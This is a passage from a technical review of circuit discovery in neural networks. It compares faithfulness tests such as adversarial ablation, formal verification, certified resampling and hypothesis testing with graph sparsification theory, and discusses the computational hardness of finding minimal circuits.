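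In a second case, the model had to close an angle bracket. Ablating one layer's attention outputs in the full model reduced the probability of the right answer from 0.547 to 0.015. A circuit of 158 pieces still gave the right answer a probability of about 1 without those outputs when everything outside the circuit was also ablated. With adversarial ablation strengths, that probability fell to 0.021, close to the full model's 0.015.

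The larger circuits also have problems. With everything else ablated, the 150-piece circuit predicts "her" with a probability of 1.000, far above the model's 0.586, because the search that selected it rewarded the right answer instead of agreement with the model. The adversarial tests were also limited, since each attack took only four steps. For the whole decomposition, 20 steps of gradient ascent raised the average KL divergence from the original model to 0.83, and 320 steps raised it to 40.2. A circuit that withstands a four-step attack could therefore still have large errors that the attack didn't find.

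Complete robustness may also be too strict a requirement. Suppose 1,000 unimportant edges each contribute +0.1 or −0.1, with half of them positive on any given input. Ablating them all does not change the output, and ablating each by a random amount causes a typical error of about 0.9. But an adversary who can see the input and ablates only the positive edges causes an error of 50. Bushnaq and colleagues would not want a method to classify such edges as important, because their contributions are just noise.

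To solve this, they make the adversary use the same strengths on a whole batch of inputs when they evaluate a decomposition. If the signs in the example vary independently from input to input, no fixed choice of strengths can cause a typical error above about 3.2. To cause a larger error, the adversary has to find edges whose contributions vary together.

### "For all ablations" and "for all $x$"

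With one choice of strengths for all inputs, the requirement resembles the sparsifier condition. Let $u_i = 1-r_i$ be the ablated fraction of edge $i$, and let $M_R$ be the part of $M$ that belongs to the removed edges. For a plain sum, the circuit must satisfy

$$u^{\top}M_R\,u \le \delta^2 \quad\text{for every } u \text{ with entries between 0 and 1}.$$

Like the spectral condition, this one bounds a quadratic form over infinitely many vectors, but the vectors describe ablations, and the inputs enter only through the averages in $M_R$. A circuit could therefore satisfy the condition for every ablation and still fail on a rare input, as happened with the third edge in the opening example.

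A graph sparsifier $C$ that keeps the original edge weights automatically survives partial ablation. Restoring some of the deleted edges adds nonnegative terms to $x^{\top}L_Cx$, so it can only move toward $x^{\top}L_Gx$, never past it. Every graph between $C$ and the full graph $G$ is therefore a sparsifier with at most the same error. In a neural network, restoring an edge can increase the error because contributions can be positive or negative.

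A reweighted sparsifier would usually fail the ablation test. Suppose ten edges each carry a signal of 1, and the sparsifier keeps one of them at ten times its strength. Restoring the other nine raises the total from 10 to 19. The test therefore classifies those nine edges as important, even though they are redundant and a sparsifier is designed to drop them.

The stricter test does let researchers combine circuits. If one circuit works on a first prompt no matter which parts outside it are ablated, and another does so on a second prompt, their union works on both, since adding one circuit to the other only restores parts that the test already allowed to be present. The union of ordinary circuits may fail because the added edges can disrupt a cancellation that made the first circuit work.

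### Several circuits for one behaviour

Two reweighted sparsifiers of the same graph can share few edges. This doesn't matter for computing cuts or solving linear systems, which only require approximately correct values. But a circuit is supposed to explain which parts of a model produce a behaviour. If two circuits with few edges in common match the model's output equally well, they suggest different explanations and different places to intervene.

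Chen and colleagues looked for such pairs deliberately. After finding one circuit, they searched for another while penalising every edge it shared with the first, and they set all removed edges to zero. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both gave the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in at least one of them. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. They found similar pairs on all the other tasks they tried, with overlaps of 5% to 11%.

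The paper argues that the model contains many competing mechanisms for a task, but its results leave room for doubt. Removing the first circuit from the full model cut accuracy to 46%, although more than 90% of the second circuit remained. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, it should have kept the model working, unless the 96 shared edges were essential or the remaining edges interfered.

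The circuits also vary partly because a loose standard of success leaves the search more freedom. When Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning repeatedly on IOI and required only the right name, 35 of the 644 edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all of them. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for all tokens, 226 of 787 did.

The theoretical explanation is a counting argument. If edges contribute roughly additively to the output, there are so many possible subsets that some very different ones must have nearly the same sum. For example, GPT-2 Small's 32,000 edges have about $2^{3{,}100}$ subsets of 400 edges. If the contributions were random and a subset had a 1% chance of matching the model closely enough on any one prompt, some subset would probably match on roughly 470 prompts at once by luck. Real contributions aren't random, and a search might never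 find such a subset, but a few hundred prompts may not be enough to rule out coincidence.

The formal theorem assumes that the network is locally linear, has no layer normalisation, and gives its answer a logit that exceeds the others by a fixed margin on every prompt. It also assumes that pruning changes the logits by less than half that margin. As written, this last condition applies to every pruned circuit, which would make even an empty circuit faithful, so it presumably refers only to the circuits being compared. The theorem shows that different circuits can give the same answers, but not that the model uses each of them as a separate mechanism.

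Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with Chen and colleagues' paper, interpret differing circuits in almost the opposite way. They ran ACDC on a copying task with words from four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, plus a mixed set. The circuits differed between bands, but two results suggest that the model handled rare and common words similarly. Edges found for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. Moving the model's internal state from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another also transferred the answer at least 94% of the time, except in the smallest model.

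Repeated runs on the same band varied almost as much. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three runs, yet the circuits worked equally well on each other's test prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable subgraphs that carry out the same computation. They recommend running it several times and keeping the edges that most runs select. In all but the smallest model, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

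The two papers are compatible if different edges can belong to one mechanism, since low overlap between edge sets doesn't show that the mechanisms differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues also compared internal signals, which comes closer to testing whether the mechanism is the same, but they studied a simple copying task and didn't search for circuits that were as different as possible.

The stricter ablation test would narrow the possibilities. Suppose two circuits for a plain sum each have error at most $\delta$ under every ablation. Then the positive contributions outside each circuit total at most $\delta$, and so do the negative ones in magnitude. Outside the *intersection* of the circuits, each total is at most $2\delta$. The shared edges alone therefore suffice, with error at most $2\delta$, and the circuits differ only in edges that contribute little. The same argument shows that if two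 spectral sparsifiers keep the original weights and have error $\varepsilon$, their intersection has error at most $2\varepsilon$. Good sparsifiers of the same graph can have little in common only because their edges can be reweighted.

Studies of real circuits differ on how well the shared edges perform. Chen and colleagues argue for many mechanisms, yet they found that 11 edges shared by their IOI circuits chose the right name over 90% of the time. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue for one mechanism, yet the edges common to all five of their conditions recovered only 14% of the circuits' accuracy in the largest model. The tasks partly explain the gap, since a guess between two names is right half the time, while copying requires the exact word from the whole vocabulary.

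When the intersection of two circuits fails, either the circuits depended on cancellation or the model has nonlinear backups. For example, if either of two heads is enough for a task, a circuit with one head and a circuit with the other can both survive every ablation while sharing neither head. Partial and adversarial ablations would help distinguish these cases, because they should break a circuit that depends on cancellation but not one with a true backup.

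## Guarantees from verification, resampling and statistics

Bushnaq and colleagues tested their circuits by attacking them, but an attack that finds no failure doesn't prove that there are none. Formal verification replaces the attack with a proof that covers every input in a region. Researchers have also obtained guarantees by rerunning a circuit search on random subsets of its data and by statistical sampling. None of these approaches uses sparsification theory.

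### Proving faithfulness over a region of inputs

Hadad and colleagues define two properties that verification software can check. Take a few reference images $x_1, \dots, x_k$, and let $Z$ contain every image whose pixels all lie within $\epsilon$ of one of them. Write $f_G(z)$ for the full model's output on $z$, and $f_C(z \mid a)$ for the circuit's output when the removed components have the values $a$. The circuit is *input-robust* if

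$$|f_C(z \mid a) - f_G(z)| \le \delta \quad\text{for every } z \in Z,$$

where $a$ is fixed in advance, for example at zero. It is *patching-robust* if

$$|f_C(x_j \mid a(z)) - f_G(x_j)| \le \delta \quad\text{for every } z \in Z \text{ and every } j,$$

where $a(z)$ contains the values that the removed components take when the full model runs on $z$. The first property varies the input and fixes the ablation, and the second does the reverse.

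A verifier normally checks whether any input in a given region can make a single network produce a given output. It calculates upper and lower limits on each neuron's value, layer by layer, and splits the problem into cases when the limits are too loose. To compare a circuit with its model, Hadad and colleagues join the two into a single network. For input robustness, both receive the same image, and the verifier must prove that their outputs never differ by more than $\delta$. For patching robustness, the circuit runs on $x_j$ while a copy of the model runs on $z$ and supplies the values for the components removed from the circuit. The verifier can check both properties at once on a network with three parts.

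The search tries removing components one at a time, as ACDC does, but keeps a removal only if the verifier proves that the circuit still has the required property. Every circuit it returns therefore comes with a proof. The table shows the average results.

| Images | Components in the model | Input-robust circuit | Patching-robust circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (runways) | 8 filters | 6.8 filters, 3 minutes | 5.4 filters, 3 minutes |
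| MNIST (digits) | 34 neurons | 15.8 neurons, 10 minutes | 17.0 neurons, 12 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 29.6 filters, 17 minutes | 34.3 filters, 48 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 72 filters | 19.2 filters, 50 minutes | 65.6 filters, 90 minutes |

The same search without a verifier took less than a second and found circuits only slightly smaller than the input-robust ones. Of the circuits found with ordinary zero or mean ablation, 33% to 63% passed the patching test, depending on the dataset. These figures exclude checks that timed out, as 31% did on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 circuits in the last column are large partly because their tolerance was only 0.1 logits, compared with 2 for input robustness.

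The proofs cover every image in a region and bound the worst case, which a score on test prompts cannot do. But in the classification tasks, they preserve only the logit of the correct class. The circuit's other logits can be badly wrong, so its answer can still change. Each proof covers the neighbourhoods of three images, all of which the model classifies correctly. The proofs therefore don't show whether a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes, which the IOI circuits failed to do.

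Hadad and colleagues also tried a condition closer to a relative error bound. It required the circuit to keep at least half of the model's original lead for the winning class over the runner-up, which preserves the choice between those two classes. On MNIST, the verified circuits averaged 12.0 neurons under this condition, compared with 5.2 for circuits found by sampling, 73% of which met the condition.

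Verification doesn't limit a circuit's size in advance. On MNIST, increasing the permitted change per pixel from 0.005 to 0.05 raised the average size from 14.5 to 28.8 of the model's 34 neurons. The CIFAR-10 search took about 41 seconds per component. At that speed, one pass over the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small would take about 15 days. Each check on GPT-2 would also be much harder, and verifying transformers of any size is still difficult.

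### Four kinds of minimal circuit

A search that removes components until it can't remove any more sounds as if it must end with the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues use a toy network to show why it may not. The network has two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components:

$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = 0.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means XOR, which is 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are equal. The network's output is the XOR of all six components. Since $v_2$ cancels $v_3$ and $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, the output is always $x_2$. A circuit passes if it gives the same output as the network on every input.

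They distinguish four kinds of minimality, from weakest to strongest. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham introduced the weakest in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025).

| Kind | Requirement | Example | How to find one | Checks for $n$ components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the circuit | $\{v_1, v_6\}$ | Binary search | About $\log_2 n$ |
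| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ | Repeated passes until nothing changes | Up to $n(n+1)/2$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ | One pass, if the test is monotonic | $n$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No passing circuit has fewer components | $\{v_1\}$ | Hitting sets, if the test is monotonic | Exponentially many in the worst case |

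(The paper's own example of a quasi-minimal circuit is $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$, but that circuit is also locally minimal.)

Greedy removal keeps five of this network's six components, although $v_1$ alone would be enough. It can delete $v_6$, but deleting any one of the other five changes the output, so the search stops. It never tests removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together, and further passes don't help.

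If the test is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail, a single greedy pass returns a subset-minimal circuit, one with no smaller passing circuit inside it. Suppose instead that the pass returned a circuit $C$ containing a smaller passing circuit $C'$, and let $c$ be a component of $C$ that is not in $C'$. When the search tried to remove $c$, the remaining circuit still contained all of $C'$, so by monotonicity it would have passed and the search would have removed $c$.

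Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring both input robustness and patching robustness gives a monotonic test under two conditions. First, the region that supplies the replacement values must contain the region of inputs. Second, if some components take certain values on one input and the rest take certain values on another, some single input must produce all of those values together.

The second condition is unrealistic for most networks. Suppose the output is $v_1 - v_2 + v_3$, where each component equals the input $x$, which lies between 0 and 1. A circuit with only $v_3$ reproduces the output exactly, because $v_1$ and $v_2$ take the same replacement value $z$ and cancel. Adding $v_1$ to the circuit changes the output from $x$ to $2x - z$, which can be wrong by as much as 1. The condition fails because no input gives $v_1$ and $v_2$ different values. If an adversary could choose each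 replacement separately, as in the adversarial ablation of Bushnaq and colleagues, the circuit with only $v_3$ would already fail. The proofs of robustness don't depend on this condition, but the claim that the circuits are subset-minimal does.

To find the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for *blocking sets*, sets of components whose removal breaks the full model. If the test is monotonic, every passing circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set, and the smallest set that meets this condition is the smallest passing circuit. Finding all the blocking sets is usually impractical, but even a partial list gives a lower bound on the circuit's size. For the MNIST network, checking every set of up to three neurons takes as many as 6,579 verifier runs. In some cases the greedy circuit matched the lower bound, which proves that it was as small as possible if the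 test was monotonic.

One search in this experiment returned an empty circuit, and Hadad and colleagues excluded it from the results. In an empty circuit, every neuron takes its value from a neighbouring image, so the output is the full model's output on that image. If that output stays within the tolerance over the whole neighbourhood, the empty circuit passes both tests. Patching robustness is therefore a weak requirement when the replacement values come from nearly identical images. On the IOI task, the replacement values come from a sentence with different names, which is a much larger change.

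### Voting over random subsets of the prompts

Verification starts from a particular set of reference inputs, and a different set could lead to a different circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, provide a guarantee against this kind of instability. Their method works with any circuit search:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset independently with probability $p_{\text{del}}$.
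2. Run the search on the remaining prompts.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, and count how often each edge appears in the resulting circuit.
4. Keep an edge if its probability of appearing is above a threshold $\tau$, and reject it if its probability of being absent is above $\tau$. Otherwise, abstain, which also leaves the edge out of the final circuit.

A statistical test accounts for the limited number of runs, so that all the decisions to keep or reject edges are correct with 99.9% confidence. The theorem then covers every dataset that differs from the original by at most

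$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

insertions, deletions or substitutions of prompts. For $\tau = p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$, this radius is 4.

If two datasets differ in $r$ prompts, random deletion removes all of those prompts with probability $p_{\text{del}}^r$, and the search then runs on the same data in both cases. An edge's probability of appearing can therefore differ between the two datasets by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^r$. If that probability is above $\tau$ on one dataset, it is above one half on the other as long as $p_{\text{del}}^r \ge 1.5 - \tau$. Solving for $r$ gives the formula for the radius.

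This argument proves only that the majority vote on each certified edge can't flip within the radius. Anani and colleagues make the stronger claim that the certified circuit itself stays the same. But with $\tau = p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$, changing four prompts could reduce an edge's probability from just over 90% to 56%. The edge would still appear in most runs, but it would no longer reach the threshold, so the method would abstain and leave it out of the circuit.

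The GPT-2 Small experiments used EAP-IG as the search and 100 prompts per task. The three tasks were IOI, IOI with longer prompts, and predicting a later year. The table compares the certified circuits with ordinary EAP-IG circuits, each at the size where it was most accurate. The shifted prompts contain distracting text that was absent from the search prompts.

| Task and test prompts | Edges kept, EAP-IG | Edges kept, certified | Accuracy, EAP-IG | Accuracy, certified | Radius |
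|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 30% | 12.9% | 100% | 100% | 9 |
| Longer IOI | 20% | 12.5% | 100% | 100% | 42 |
| Later year | 4% | 1.0% | 100% | 100% | 50 |
| IOI, shifted | 80% | 48.7% | 99% | 100% | 8 |
| Longer IOI, shifted | 30% | 29.7% | 85% | 91% | 42 |
| Later year, shifted | 4% | 0.8% | 100% | 100% | 59 |

Voting made most of the circuits considerably smaller without reducing their accuracy. The comparison somewhat favours the certified circuits, because Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of $\tau$ and $p_{\text{del}}$ and reported the one with the best test results. The circuits are still large. The smaller of the two for ordinary IOI has about 4,200 edges, ten times as many as the Edge Pruning circuit, although the two studies used different prompts and measures.

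The radii of 42 and above required $p_{\text{del}} = 0.99$. With 100 prompts, this would leave an average of one prompt per run, and 37% of the runs would have none. An edge could then appear in more than 85% of the runs only if the search returned it even without data, or if the procedure redrew the empty samples. Redrawing would violate the proof's assumption that deletions are independent.

Even a perfect certificate of this kind would guarantee only stability, meaning that the majority vote on each edge stays the same when the prompts used for the search change. The theorem does not bound the circuit's error on any prompt or limit its size. A search that returned the same arbitrary subgraph for any data would produce a unanimous vote on every edge, although its circuit would have nothing to do with the behaviour.

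The accuracy figures don't establish faithfulness either. On the shifted prompts for longer IOI, the full model was right 79% of the time and the certified circuit 91%, so they must have disagreed on at least 12% of the prompts. In an experiment with image classifiers, the full model was right on 7% of a set of unusually difficult photographs and the certified circuits for the individual classes on 94%, so they must have disagreed on at least 87%. Each of these circuits was also tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that always answered "crocodile" would have scored 100%.

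### What fresh prompts can establish

The simplest guarantee of faithfulness needs neither a verifier nor a special search. Fix a circuit, choose a score between 0 and 1, such as agreement with the model, and draw $n$ new prompts independently from some distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average score on those prompts is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

of the true average with at least 95% confidence. With $n = 1{,}000$, this is about 0.043. If a circuit agrees with its model on 95% of 1,000 fresh prompts, its true agreement rate is almost certainly above 90%.

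The bound holds for a network and circuit of any size, and for any ablation rule, provided the test uses the same rule. It does not apply directly to the KL divergence or the recovered logit difference, because they have no upper limit. It also covers only an average over one distribution of prompts.

The prompts must be new because a search can pick a circuit that happens to do well on the prompts it used. A bound that held for every circuit the search could have returned would remove the need for new prompts, but achieving an error of 0.043 for all 400-edge subgraphs of GPT-2 Small at once would take about 580,000 prompts. Testing a finished circuit on 1,000 new prompts takes far less computation.

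Rare failures require much larger samples. If a circuit agrees with the model on all 1,000 prompts, the true rate of disagreement could still be 0.3%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about 3 million prompts with no disagreements. The model's errors are rare too. Zhang and colleagues found 225 errors among 26,000 prompts, so a random sample of 1,000 of those prompts would contain about nine. Measuring agreement on errors to within 0.043 would take 1,000 errors, which at that rate means running the model on about 116,000 prompts. Only the model has to run on all of them, so this is practical for a small model.

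### Testing published circuits

A confidence interval shows how accurately researchers know a circuit's score, but not whether the score is good. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, treat this as a problem of statistical testing. They applied three strict tests to four circuits from trained transformers and to two that Tracr had compiled from known programs:

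- **Equivalence:** On a random prompt, the circuit and the model should each have a roughly equal chance of doing the task better.
- **Independence:** After ablating the circuit, the performance of the rest of the model should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** Removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge that the researchers had added at random.

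The two compiled circuits passed all three tests. The circuits from trained models did less well:

| Circuit | Prompts where the circuit did better than the model | p-value for independence | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating an earlier sequence (induction) | 3% | 0.669 | Yes |
| IOI | 24% | 0.01 | No |
| Later year | 7% | below 0.001 | No |
| Variable names in documentation | 10% | 0.01 | Unclear |

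To pass the equivalence test, a circuit had to outperform the full model on roughly 40% to 60% of the prompts. All four circuits fell outside this range and failed. Only the induction circuit passed the independence test. The paper's main results conflict with its appendix on whether the docstring circuit is minimal. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges from the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit, without much effect on faithfulness.

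Passing the equivalence and independence tests is weak evidence because it means only that the tests did not detect a difference. With few enough prompts, almost any circuit would pass, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real difference. The equivalence test also does not measure the size of the differences, so a circuit that is always worse by a negligible amount fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half passes.

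Two easier tests compare a circuit with 100 random ones. In the first, the circuit must be more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a chosen size, which in practice requires beating 96 of the 100. The IOI and later-year circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. This rules out chance as the reason they are faithful, but it does not bound their error, because a random circuit missing a few essential edges can be very unfaithful.

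The second test is whether ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random one. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model. But when Shi and colleagues ablated with signals from corrupted prompts, ablating the IOI or later-year circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. They conclude that this kind of damage is not enough to judge a circuit's quality. With zero ablation, neither circuit's ablation did more damage than ablating the entire model.

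### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

A faster search may not solve the problem of circuit size, because finding a small circuit is computationally hard. Adolfi and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons, treating individual neurons as the components and using zero ablation. Given a network, one input and a number $u$, the task is to find a circuit with at most $u$ neurons that gives the network's output on that input. They prove that this is *NP-hard*, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the network unless P = NP. The problem remains hard when the network's depth is limited, and many versions remain hard even if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size. Requiring the circuit to match the network on all inputs can make the problem harder still.

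Cancellation alone makes the search hard. Suppose the output on one input is a sum of contributions, and the circuit must reproduce it exactly. A smaller circuit exists only if some of the contributions add up to zero. Deciding whether such a set exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. If all the contributions are positive, none can cancel, and we can easily find the smallest circuit within a given error by sorting the contributions and keeping the largest.

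These results describe the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. Hadad and colleagues sometimes found provably smallest circuits for their MNIST network, assuming monotonicity, even though their method requires solving an NP-complete problem. Adolfi and colleagues show that weaker goals are feasible. For a graph with as many edges as GPT-2 Small's, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about 15 checks, but it guarantees only that one of the remaining edges is necessary.

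Sparsifiers avoid this difficulty partly because they don't have to be as small as possible. Leverage sampling meets its size bound without searching for the sparsest approximation of the given graph. The quadratic form is also much simpler than a network's output, and one can check the spectral condition in polynomial time by computing eigenvalues. Checking exactly whether a ReLU circuit stays close to its model over a region of inputs is NP-hard, even when the circuit is given.
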